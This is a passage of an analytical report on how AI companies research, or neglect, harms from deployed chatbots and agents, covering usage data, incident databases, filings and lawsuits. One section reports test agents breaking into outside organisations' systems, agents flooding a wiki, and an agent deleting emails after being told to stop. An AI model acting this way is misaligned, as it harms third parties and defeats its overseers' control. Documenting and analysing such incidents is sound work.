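| Tamkin and colleagues, on Claude | Use | Excluded | The method, by trying it on public chats |
| Sharma and colleagues, on Claude | Model behaviour and signs of harm | Not covered | The instructions given to the models |
| Phang and colleagues, ChatGPT conversations | Emotional cues | Not covered | The classifiers |
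| Phang and colleagues, trial | Participants' well-being | Not covered | The plan registered in advance and MIT's separate report |
| OpenAI, misalignment reports | Model behaviour | Not the subject | Very little, unless a model left public traces |

The most serious gap, in the third column, is that none of these studies covers the products that other companies build on the models, such as the hiring tool and many companion apps. Tamkin and colleagues say they left out business customers to focus on individual use. That is a reasonable choice for one study, but Strauss and colleagues criticise it because these products may lack the developers' own safeguards.

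Anthropic would find this gap hard to close even if it wanted to. Its agreements with some business customers prevent it from retaining their data, so it would have no conversations from them to analyse. Even with the data, it would need the companies that build and use these products to take part in the research, as in the hiring example.

Anyone can run the published classifiers on other conversations, but only Anthropic can confirm that the rate of distorted beliefs in its sample was 0.048%. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem with its own product, which makes the finding more credible. The greater worry is unpublished company studies with embarrassing results, which outsiders have no way to count.

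### What university researchers can see

Researchers outside the companies can use a few public collections of conversations. Two of the best known are WildChat, whose users got free access to a chatbot in exchange for their chats, and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Tamkin and colleagues compared both with Claude's conversations. WildChat has many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has more people testing what a model can and will do. The rate of harm in either collection would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate among ordinary customers.

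Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories, which lets them interview the donors afterwards. But people are unlikely to donate the conversations they are most ashamed of, which may be the ones that matter.

Most academics instead test public models, which requires no one's permission but produces no usage data.

Incident reports come closer to real events, but many depend on what companies disclose. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of cases in which AI agents misbehaved. It includes 24 incidents from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published and two that companies shared anonymously. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or notice.

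Mother Jones, citing Axios, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models bypassed safeguards, mostly in internal tests. Most of the results are not public, though none of the cases is known to have caused tangible harm.

Outsiders sometimes find incidents themselves. In September 2026 researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* explains that OpenAI already knew about the episode but had decided not to disclose it, because the company did not consider it a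 security incident and had reported similar behaviour before.

The researchers could do this only because the agents wrote on a public website. When a chatbot persuades someone that their family is spying on them, the evidence is in a private conversation stored on the company's servers.

### Three data feeds and three levels of access

Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access to these records, much as financial regulators require firms to report trades. For high-risk applications, companies would provide three data feeds:

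- **event logs**, with mathematical protection for users' privacy
- **system traces**, which record the steps a system took between a request and its answer
- **model manifests**, which list a model's version, training methods and known limitations

Together, the feeds would let researchers link changes in behaviour to changes in the model. In April 2025, for example, they might have seen flattery increase on the day OpenAI changed GPT-4o.

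Verified academics would get data samples up to a fixed limit. Accredited auditors would see more but would have to sign confidentiality agreements, and regulators would have subpoena-like power to demand records. Companies that shared data and researchers who studied it would have some legal protection, and misuse would be penalised.

The privacy protection that Strauss and colleagues suggest for the event logs is differential privacy. It adds random noise to published results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data were included. For every possible result, it guarantees that

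probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without them

and the same is true with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, since e^0.1 ≈ 1.105.

If a company published the number of users who showed signs of distorted beliefs, the usual method at this level of privacy would add noise with a standard deviation of about 14 (√2 ÷ 0.1). The noise hardly matters if the true number is 700, but it makes a count of five in a small town useless.

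This works well for counts but much less well for conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are difficult to apply to Clio because its summaries are rich text. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies could share data with little effort, because existing monitoring software already records it in similar formats. But a common format doesn't make the text of private conversations safe to share, which is a much harder problem than recording it.

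The limit on academics' samples could also leave them with too few relevant conversations to study. At the rate that Sharma and colleagues found, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about five with signs of distorted beliefs. Academics would need either a much larger sample or one that deliberately included more conversations about relationships and health. Only the company could select those, because doing so would require classifying every conversation first.

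### Privacy, trade secrets and lawsuits

Privacy is the most serious objection to wider access. The woman in Leeds did not agree to let a university read about her pregnancy, and deleting her name may not hide her identity if the text mentions the shop. Summaries also carry some risk. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from the kind that Clio produces.

One way for outside researchers to study usage data without seeing users' conversations is to have the company run the analysis for them. A university team could, for example, write a classifier that detects dangerous advice on eating disorders. The company would run it on its own servers and return only the totals, and an auditor would check that it had done so properly. The published studies already work much like this, except that the companies choose the questions. Without access to the conversations, outsiders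 would struggle to investigate an odd result.

Companies also worry about competitors. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that usage data could reveal information about a company's customers to rivals, and that this creates pressure to withhold data even when releasing them would be in the public interest. Confidentiality agreements with auditors would help, but they would also limit what the public learns. A company has good reason to keep its training methods secret, but the number of users who expressed regret is much less useful to a competitor. Researchers could do many studies without knowing the training methods, as long as they knew which version of the model people were using.

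Companies also risk lawsuits, since logs that reveal bias or manipulation could become evidence against them. Strauss and colleagues want legal protection modelled on that given to US banks, which must report suspicious transactions and are protected from civil liability for reports they file in good faith.

The comparison is useful but limited. Banks may not reveal that a report exists, which suits a criminal investigation but not research that others need to read and criticise. The protection would also have to be narrow, covering only lawsuits over a company's sharing of its logs. Someone harmed by the company's chatbot should still be able to sue over that harm, because otherwise the company could escape responsibility by disclosing the problem.

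A duty to share logs might also encourage companies to keep fewer of them, so any such rule would need to specify which records companies must keep and for how long.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Existing laws require companies to report some serious incidents but give researchers little access to data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The Act's definition is narrower and centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk.

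OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly has a section on identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. But many of the harms in the company studies probably wouldn't qualify as such incidents. Losing a friend by sending a message that Claude wrote is a real harm, but neither law was written for it.

Some misbehaviour by models also falls outside the reporting rules. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. As The Next Web points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki don't fit neatly into either category. A broader definition would help, such as the one in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which includes both events that caused harm and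 events that could have.

Neither the AI Act nor the California law gives university researchers a general right to usage data. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets approved researchers request data, but only from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large.

The United States has no national equivalent of these reporting duties. OpenAI has said it is working on ways to report safety incidents to the US government, and in September 2026 it called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It wants these rules to be "capability-based", which suggests that a company's duties would depend on what its models can do. Such a law could require extensive testing of a powerful new model without requiring anyone to find out how its users are faring.

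## Recorded harms compared with research attention

People are, to some extent, being harmed in areas that AI companies publish little about, as would be expected if the companies neglect harms in use. Scams and political manipulation made up about a third of the cases that the AI Incident Database added in mid-2026, while Strauss and colleagues found only eight company papers on misinformation in just over five years. But the database mostly records what journalists report, and often nobody knows whose AI was involved. The contrast between research before release and real-world harm is also less clear because in 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during companies' tests.

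### How incident databases are compiled

An incident database is a public collection of reported cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and experts, and gives each incident a number. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 into ten groups.

| Type of harm | Incidents | Share |
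|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | 18% |
| Political influence and disinformation | 25 | 17% |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 | 13% |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 12% |
| Sexual images made without consent | 12 | 8% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 8% |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or delusions | 11 | 7% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 7% |
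| Policing, military and other institutional decisions | 8 | 5% |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 | 3% |

Atherton warns against reading these numbers as frequencies. In the political group, for example, 14 of the 25 incidents concern Kosovo. Reports of faked videos around an election there prompted him to search older local press coverage, where he found cases that international media had barely covered. A similar search in another country might have produced a similar cluster. The batch also includes many older events, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

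The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, automates most of this work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service scans over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and news unrelated to AI. An incident has led to harm, such as injury or a violation of rights, while a hazard could plausibly lead to harm. If articles about the same event suggest different labels, the event is given the most common one. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

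In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,565 entries, roughly twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database had recorded by the end of July. Much of the difference comes from what each database counts as an entry. Nine of the monitor's 17 newest entries were hazards, including a warning by Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity, which the monitor lists under the harm type "Physical (death)". The total is therefore not a measure of harm, because it includes predictions of harm.

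MIT publishes a tracker in which a language model has classified every case in the AI Incident Database. Only 2% of the cases happened before deployment, and people intentionally caused about half of all cases. The largest group is malicious use, mostly fraud and manipulation. In an earlier version of the tracker, systems that generate video, voices or images accounted for around half of all reported incidents. The labels are only indicative, though MIT says they match experts' labels about as well as two experts' labels match each other.

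Most products can harm the public only after release, so the 2% figure would probably be low even if every harm originated in training. It is therefore not strong evidence that research before release is aimed at the wrong place. A car with bad brakes crashes on the road, but the manufacturer should still have tested the brakes in the factory. Deciding where research is needed would require knowing at what point someone could have prevented each harm, which the tracker does not record.

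### Incidents beside papers

Five of Atherton's groups roughly match four of the risk areas in Strauss and colleagues' count of papers. The table combines scams with political influence because the search terms for misinformation included "phishing" and "spam". It compares shares within these four areas because most papers on generative AI have nothing to do with harm, so comparing shares of all papers with shares of all incidents would be meaningless.

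| Area | Incidents | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and scams | 52 (60%) | 8 (19%) | 53 (47%) |
| Factual errors | 19 (22%) | 24 (56%) | 28 (25%) |
| Chatbots' effects on behaviour | 11 (13%) | 6 (14%) | 16 (14%) |
| Hiring, marketing and pricing | 5 (6%) | 5 (12%) | 16 (14%) |

The topics of university papers match the incident record much more closely than those of company papers. More than half of the company papers concern factual errors, which make up about a fifth of the incidents, and the proportions for misinformation are almost the reverse. Leaving out the 14 political incidents from Kosovo lowers the share of incidents involving misinformation and scams to 52%, even closer to the universities' 47%. On this evidence, companies publish relatively little about the harms that reach the news most often.

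The match in the third row is weaker than it looks, because the search terms for behaviour included sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking, whereas most of the eleven chatbot incidents involve violence against other people. In one, ChatGPT allegedly helped to plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots, and Chalkidis and Søgaard found almost none.

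The whole comparison is rough. The papers end in March 2025 and the incidents were added more than a year later, so researchers could hardly have responded to many of them. The table also has only 43 company papers. The search for misinformation omitted "deepfake" and "scam", which describe many of the incidents, so it might have missed a company paper on detecting cloned voices.

News coverage also favours some harms over others. A fake video of a president is public and easy to describe, but an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may never find out, so reporters may not either. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others come and go or decline. A theme's share can fall because journalists lose interest, even if the harm is as common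 as before. TIME reported in January 2026 that researchers were borrowing techniques from disease surveillance to help interpret such noisy data.

The databases don't record how many people use each system. At least eight of the eleven chatbot incidents involve ChatGPT or the model behind it, but ChatGPT has an enormous number of users, so this does not show that it is more dangerous than its rivals. A rate would require dividing the incidents by the number of users or conversations:

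rate = incidents ÷ conversations

Anthropic could calculate the rate of distorted beliefs in conversations because it had the conversations. The incident databases have an incomplete count of harms and no count of total interactions, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

A count of incidents also doesn't measure severity. At a college graduation in Arizona, an AI system skipped or misread students' names. In Iran, an AI targeting system was reportedly implicated in a deadly US strike on a primary school. Each counts as one incident in the table. The MIT tracker rates severity in 13 categories of harm, which would allow a fairer comparison, but its model can rate only what the news reports describe.

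Better research by the five companies might not have prevented these harms. A criminal who clones a voice may use a small developer's product or a free model on a home computer. Harm in an area that a company rarely studies is stronger evidence against the company if its own product is involved, as in most of the chatbot cases.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges also have to tell investors about important events in public filings. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether AI incidents appear in these filings. Of 1,389 cases from the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026, they matched 307 to 21 listed US companies. Most of the others involved private companies, such as OpenAI, or organisations that the researchers could not identify with confidence. In 398 cases the database named no organisation,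 only individuals or general groups such as "scammers".

For each of the 307 incidents, the researchers searched the company's annual and quarterly reports and its announcements of major events from the following 12 months, and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
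| Only general language about that technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only seven incidents (2.3%) could be identified in any way. The general language was often only loosely relevant. It covered both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and just one of the two in the other 194. For example, a company whose AI had discriminated against someone might warn that its AI could produce inaccurate answers.

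Most of the seven disclosures concerned incidents that led to financial losses or legal proceedings. Zillow, a property website, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million in connection with the suspension and restructuring of Cruise, its self-driving car company. No disclosure could be identified for any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, or for any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

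The exact number is uncertain because a second researcher disagreed with all three classifications in the "legal consequence" row, so Chincholikar and Chawla give a range of five to seven. They also read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other incidents and found no disclosures that their search had missed. With a sample of that size, the search could still have missed disclosures for as many as 7% of the other incidents, but even then filings would leave about nine in ten of the incidents unidentified.

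This shows that investors can't use filings to learn which AI incidents a company has been involved in, but not that the companies hid anything or broke the law. Companies generally have to report what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one false answer from a chatbot rarely affects the value of Google's parent company. No general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during this period. Some incidents may have appeared in press releases or on company websites, which the study did not cover.

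The study also doesn't show whether the companies did research on these harms. Lawyers and accountants decide what goes into a filing, and a company can study a problem for years without mentioning it to investors, or disclose a lawsuit without doing any research. The study's list of incidents would still be a good starting point for finding out. Someone could take the 86 incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent, and look for Google papers on the same technology and type of harm, published before or after each incident. That would test the link between harm and research much more directly than comparing two sets of totals.

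### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Strauss and colleagues regard lawsuits as early warnings that should guide priorities in safety research. Their main example is a group of cases against Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. Families allege that its chatbots were addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

The best known of these cases is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. Courts assume at this stage that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling meant that a chatbot's developer could in principle be liable for such a death. The judge did not decide whether this chatbot had caused it. In January 2026 Garcia and several other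 families agreed to settle with the companies, which would end their cases without a court deciding what happened.

OpenAI faces similar allegations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued the company over his suicide. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was the cause. Atherton's list of incidents includes claims that OpenAI failed to intervene in conversations before the suicide of Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, and that GPT-4o reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide. Both appear in the database as allegations.

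A transcript can show what a chatbot wrote to someone in distress, but it is much harder to show that the person would have acted differently without it, because people in crisis may turn to a chatbot for the same reasons that put them at risk. A version of this problem arose in OpenAI's trial with MIT, which found that the heaviest users were also the loneliest. A court has to decide whether the chatbot changed what one person did, while research can answer that question only for groups, so each could help the other but not replace it.

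Lawsuits are also an uneven guide to what needs studying. They are most common where someone has a strong legal claim, good evidence and enough money at stake to pay lawyers, all of which apply to copyright. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright cases against AI developers by 2025, and Anthropic has since agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. If researchers followed litigation, they would put copyright well ahead of suicide, and few people would consider that the right order.

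The self-harm cases do support a narrower criticism, that very little published research deals with this harm even though millions of people use the products and the alleged harm is as serious as harm to an individual can be. But Character.AI is not one of the five companies in Strauss and colleagues' count, so the Garcia case is weak evidence about those companies' research, except perhaps Google's. OpenAI had already published its research on emotional use when the Raines sued, but that doesn't show whether it had used the research to make ChatGPT safer.

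### When the tests themselves caused harm

Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about autonomous models leads companies to prioritise "speculative future dangers" over existing problems. When they wrote in 2025, there were few examples of a model doing real damage on its own initiative. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also entered three organisations' systems without authorisation during tests.

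A September 2026 entry in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers breaches by both companies' systems and classes them as an incident, meaning that actual harm occurred. A language model wrote the entry, so its details need checking against other accounts. Mother Jones reports milder cases in which OpenAI's agents interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. OpenAI did not consider any of these a breach.

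These events don't fit the usual contrast between research before release and real-world harm. Real organisations had to deal with intrusions, but the people affected were not customers and the harm did not come from using a product on the market. It therefore doesn't count as downstream harm in the sense used here, and a survey of harms from released products would miss it.

The behaviour was also of a kind that much alignment research is meant to prevent, in which a model pursues a goal by means its developers did not authorise. This connects such research to real events. Smaller failures of control have occurred in everyday use too. In February 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of alignment at Meta and carried on after she told it to stop. The AI Incident Database (2026) noted a pronounced cluster of incidents involving agents among those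 it added that spring.

Still, breaking into a company's computers is much less serious than the catastrophes that worry researchers most. The incidents show that models can act outside their limits and that the barriers around a test can fail, but they aren't enough to estimate how likely people are to permanently lose control of an AI system or how much harm would follow.

Critics of the companies can also cite these events. Strauss and colleagues mainly argue that a model's behaviour in the laboratory poorly predicts its behaviour in the world, and here the companies misjudged what would happen when a test was connected to the world. Preventing a repeat requires live monitoring, records of what each agent does and a quick way to report problems to outsiders. These are the methods of deployment-stage research, which developers now also need before release.

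### Three standards for neglect

To judge whether companies neglect real-world harms, we need a standard for how much research those harms should get. One possible standard is that research should be proportional to recorded harm. People who cite incident counts or lawsuits as evidence of neglect are using this standard, at least implicitly. Its advantage is that it relies on events that have happened, but it leaves out whatever is missing from the record.

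Another is that research should be in proportion to expected harm, including harm that nobody reports and rare catastrophes:

expected harm = chance of the event × number of people it would harm

A third standard asks where one more study would help most. A harm can be enormous and still be a poor subject for the next study, either because hundreds of researchers already work on it or because nobody knows how to make progress. On this standard, what matters is

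value of one more study = expected harm × share of that harm the study would prevent

The following example uses invented numbers to compare three topics. All figures are people seriously harmed per year, except for the percentages.

| | Voice-cloning scams | Dependence on chatbots | Loss of control over AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded harm | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Expected harm | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
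| Share that one more study would prevent | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| People the study would protect | 1 | 40 | 10 |

In this example, most scam victims report the scam, so recorded and expected harm are almost the same. Dependence on chatbots is mostly private, so only one case in twenty is recorded. Loss of control has never happened, but it has an assumed 1 in 1,000 chance each year of happening and harming ten million people, so the expected harm is 10,000 people a year.

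Each standard puts a different topic first. Judged by recorded harm, scams deserve the most research and loss of control deserves none. Judged by expected harm, loss of control deserves five times as much research as dependence on chatbots and ten times as much as scams. Judged by how much harm one more study would prevent, the next study should be about dependence, because so few people have studied it that another study would prevent 2% of the harm.

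Two people who accept the same standard can still disagree, because the chance of a catastrophe is a guess. If it were 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the expected harm from loss of control would be 100 people a year, and the topic would come last on all three standards. If it were 1 in 100, the topic would come first on the second and third. On the third standard, it overtakes dependence on chatbots once the chance exceeds 1 in 250. We can't determine from counts of papers or incidents whether the chance is that high, though the breaches of 2026 give some reason to raise the estimate.

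The invented 2% matters just as much. Researchers usually learn more from the first good study of a subject than from the hundredth, which favours research on emotional dependence because there are so few papers on it. But a university team without usage data might learn very little from one more study, so its figure could be closer to 0.1%. A company with millions of conversations could learn far more by studying the same question, so a gap in the research may be a more serious failing for the company than for the university.

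## Why a company might prefer research before release

Companies publish little research on systems in use, although they hold the usage data. The usual explanation is commercial. Engineers can fix a flaw they find before release, while a published study of harm to customers can lead to lawsuits and lost sales. This explains why a company would keep its findings private better than it explains why a company would not look for them. It also can't be the whole explanation, because universities have no chatbots to sell and seem to publish just as little of this research.

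### Lawsuits, rivals and existential risk

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies' interest in profit conflicts with rigorous research on their released products. Their argument rests on roughly four premises:

1. Companies can see harm in their usage data that outsiders can't.
2. Publishing evidence of harm makes lawsuits, regulation and lost sales more likely.
3. The credit a company gets for openness doesn't make up for these costs.
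4. Research on unreleased models doesn't carry the same costs.

If all four are true, a company that wants to make money will publish less about its users than about its models.

The premise about usage data is well supported, and it is plausible that evidence of harm attracts lawsuits. It is less clear whether openness benefits a company. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published large studies of harm to their users, so they must sometimes expect to benefit from publishing, or have other motives.

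The weakest claim is that research before release avoids these drawbacks. Delaney and colleagues discuss "model organisms", simple AI models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave so that they can study the problem. They warn that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent when something goes wrong if the company demonstrably knew how its products might be unsafe. This research can take place long before release, so the legal danger comes from knowing about a problem and not solving it, regardless of when the company found it.

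Competition is an even less certain reason. Strauss and colleagues argue that it leads companies to focus on making products people enjoy using rather than on wider effects, and to keep research private to protect their position. But if companies only wanted to keep useful knowledge from rivals, they would be more likely to withhold new training methods than figures on how many users became lonely.

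Some of Strauss and colleagues' examples also concern products rather than research. After families sued Character.AI, Meta allowed its chatbots to take part in explicit romantic role-play, and OpenAI removed restrictions on generating images of real people. These decisions may have been reckless, but a company could make them with or without careful study.

Strauss and colleagues give a separate explanation based on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They trace alignment research and evaluations to a philosophy that unlikely catastrophes deserve great weight and that the model itself is the danger, because it might come to act on its own. They compare this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth acting on. They say the philosophy spread through company research and then reached universities through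 centres at Berkeley and Stanford.

Profit and fear of catastrophe could both lead a company to do research before release, but they would favour different research. Profit alone would give a company little reason to study whether models seek power, and a company that cared only about extinction would have little reason to stop its chatbot from inventing court cases.

### Doing research without publishing it

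A harm that a company studied privately and one it never studied look the same in a count of papers, but the difference matters to users. If OpenAI finds that ChatGPT gives bad advice about medicines and quietly corrects it, ChatGPT's users are safer. But other developers learn nothing, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the correction worked.

Strauss and colleagues accept that companies revise their models in response to user feedback. They describe companies as collecting exhaustive records but rarely sharing them outside the company, so much of their argument is about publishing. Companies have an ordinary business reason to study any harm that drives customers away.

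Fear of lawsuits can still discourage the research itself. In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other, so a private study may become public while the company is being sued. A cautious lawyer might advise against starting the study.

Companies also have reasons to withhold research done before release. Delaney and colleagues suspect that work on robustness is especially likely to stay private, because it could help attackers get around a model's defences. They add that foreign governments might exploit some results, and that researchers may not want to spend time writing a paper.

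Papers on models can help a company recruit. Delaney and colleagues note that impressive interpretability work appeals to skilled engineers, even if most customers never notice it. A paper on a new method shows what the company's researchers can do, while even a good study of how many users became dependent on its chatbot mainly shows that the company has a problem.

### A flaw that costs $3 million or $33 million

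The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a chatbot has a flaw that makes it give some people dangerous advice about medicines. Finding the flaw costs the company $1 million and fixing it costs $2 million. If the company finds and fixes the flaw before release, it pays $3 million and nobody is harmed.

Now suppose the company has already released the chatbot and the flaw has hurt people. The company could study its users, fix the flaw and publish the results, which would cost it $30 million in lawsuits and lost sales. It could also study them and fix the flaw without telling anyone, or not study them at all. In either case, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will discover the harm. That would cost the company $30 million if it didn't know about the harm and $60 million if it had known and said nothing.

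The middle column below gives the average cost of each choice. For instance, not looking costs 20% of $30 million, or $6 million.

| Choice | Cost when ignorance is cheap | Cost when ignorance is punished |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release and fix the flaw | $3 million | $3 million |
| Don't study users | $6 million | $40 million |
| Study users, fix the flaw and keep quiet | $15 million | $53 million |
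| Study users, fix the flaw and publish | $33 million | $18 million |

When a company loses little money by not knowing whether its chatbot harms users, testing before release is the least expensive research it can do, and publishing a study of users is the most expensive. So once the chatbot is on sale, the company saves money by not studying its effects on users.

This changes if the research also improves the product. If fixing the flaw brought in $10 million of extra sales, a private study would cost $5 million overall, slightly less than not doing one. The company would do the research but still not publish it. But if customers liked the flaw, as people often like flattery, fixing it would reduce sales, and the company would have even less reason to study it. This would encourage companies to study the harms that annoy customers and ignore the ones that customers enjoy.

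### When not knowing costs more than publishing

In the last column, outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering the harm. A company that never looked then pays $80 million, because courts and customers blame it for not checking, and one that hid what it knew pays $100 million. Publishing is now the cheapest choice after release, costing $15 million in lawsuits and lost sales, because regulators and customers give the company credit for coming forward.

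More generally, publishing costs less than not looking if

chance of discovery × cost of not having looked > cost of study and fix + cost of publishing

Better access for outside researchers raises the chance of discovery, but that alone may not give the company a financial reason to look. With the original costs, even if discovery were certain, not looking would cost $30 million and looking would cost $33 million. For looking to save money, not having looked must also cost more than publishing does.

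Courts can push a company to look for harm by holding it responsible for harm it should have known about, not only harm it did know about. Customers and investors can push it too. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) discusses insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence as ways to make companies measure and reduce the risks of AI. For example, an insurer could charge the maker of a hiring tool more if the maker had no data on whom the tool rejects. A chain of shops could refuse to buy the tool without such data, and the maker would then have to ask the developer of the AI model behind the tool for help.

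Regulators can require the research directly. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe Chinese measures on human-like chatbots that include assessing risks to users' mental health and limiting how long people use them, although the measures' exact scope is unclear.

However, a company that has to study its users after release can still choose an easy test if it decides what to measure. Delaney and colleagues raise the same problem with evaluations before release, which companies may want to develop themselves and have a reason to make easy to pass. Paying an outside evaluator only partly solves the problem, because the evaluator may want to be hired again.

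Testing before release costs $3 million in both columns, so it remains the best choice for any flaw that a test can find. The company can't use it for harms that develop over months of use, so for those it can only choose among the other three rows.

### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues analysed companies' incentives partly to allow for the research that companies don't publish. They considered three:

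- **Reputation**: a company with a good safety record can attract staff and customers, and avoid the damage of a serious incident.
- **Regulation**: some research helps a company to comply with current or expected rules.
- **Usefulness**: some safety research also makes the product better.

Companies have three reasons to research training models with human feedback. It makes chatbots less likely to insult people, which protects the company's reputation. It also makes them less likely to produce hate speech or advice on committing crimes, which regulators may prohibit. The largest benefit is usefulness, because a model trained this way is much better at working out what the user wants and doing it.

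The incentives are weaker for some methods in the same area. In "debate", two copies of an AI model argue with each other and a human judges which is right. This might help people supervise models that know more than they do. Debate is far from ready for commercial use, so Delaney and colleagues expect companies to put more effort into methods that will be useful sooner.

This explanation fits the report's count, in which human feedback was the largest area, with 31 of 80 papers. But the count is not an independent test, because the explanation comes from the same report. A better test would be the report's forecast that companies would probably continue to neglect model organisms, safety when several AI systems interact, and new kinds of AI that are safe by design. Repeating the count could show whether that forecast was right.

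The same incentives can be used to analyse emotional dependence on chatbots, a harm that Delaney and colleagues did not consider. Research on dependence might improve a company's reputation for caring about users, but it would also draw attention to the problem. Few rules require such research. If the remedy is for people to use the chatbot less, acting on the findings would make the product less profitable. On this analysis, a company has much less reason to study dependence than to study human feedback, even though dependence affects people now.

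Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out the values of companies' staff and leaders. They acknowledge that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks, but found it unclear how this would affect the choice of research areas and thought profit might matter more as AI became more lucrative. They make a partial exception for interpretability, suggesting that Anthropic's history and values may explain better than commercial incentives why it wrote most of the papers in that area.

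### Compliance, comfort and easy progress

Chalkidis and Søgaard asked why both companies and academics publish so little on addiction and the loss of skills. They suggest five connected reasons.

Companies have to obey the law, so they prioritise harms that regulators already cover, such as discrimination. They also have a commercial incentive to make products that customers trust and feel comfortable using, which favours work on false statements and offensive content. Some harms are easier to identify than others. A researcher can recognise a violent image by looking at it, but a person's growing dependence is hard to notice early on. Progress is also easier on harms that have labelled examples and standard tests, which makes them especially attractive to academics under pressure to publish. Chalkidis and Søgaard believe that the industry has captured academic research because it has the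 money, the computing power and many of the best researchers, and that academics follow its lead.

They say the list relies heavily on their own perception and isn't exhaustive, so it is best read as a set of hypotheses. Only compliance and commercial incentives are specific to companies. Tangibility and ease of progress would affect a researcher at any institution.

Chalkidis and Søgaard say that the law and customers' comfort lead companies to give bias a high priority, whereas Strauss and colleagues say that attention to bias has declined as commercial pressure has grown. Both could be right if companies still work on bias but write less about it, which would fit Reuel and colleagues' finding that release reports have become less detailed. But if commercial incentives can explain both more and less attention to bias, we can't learn much about those incentives from evidence about bias.

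### Reasons that have nothing to do with profit

Some people at AI companies sincerely believe that catastrophic risks matter most. If a harm is small and reversible, a company can release a product, learn from its mistakes and improve it. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, learning from the first mistake might come too late. Anyone who thinks such an event is reasonably likely has a good reason to concentrate on preventing it before release. Strauss and colleagues call this outlook an ideology, but that doesn't show it is wrong. The outlook doesn't justify ignoring systems already in use, though, since monitoring may catch a dangerous capability that pre-release tests missed.

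A company may also have practical reasons to act early on everyday harms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes the view that measures taken when developers train and release a model can reduce the risks of its later uses. This view is especially persuasive for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the opposing argument that even very sophisticated advance assessments can't reliably anticipate harms that arise only through real use.

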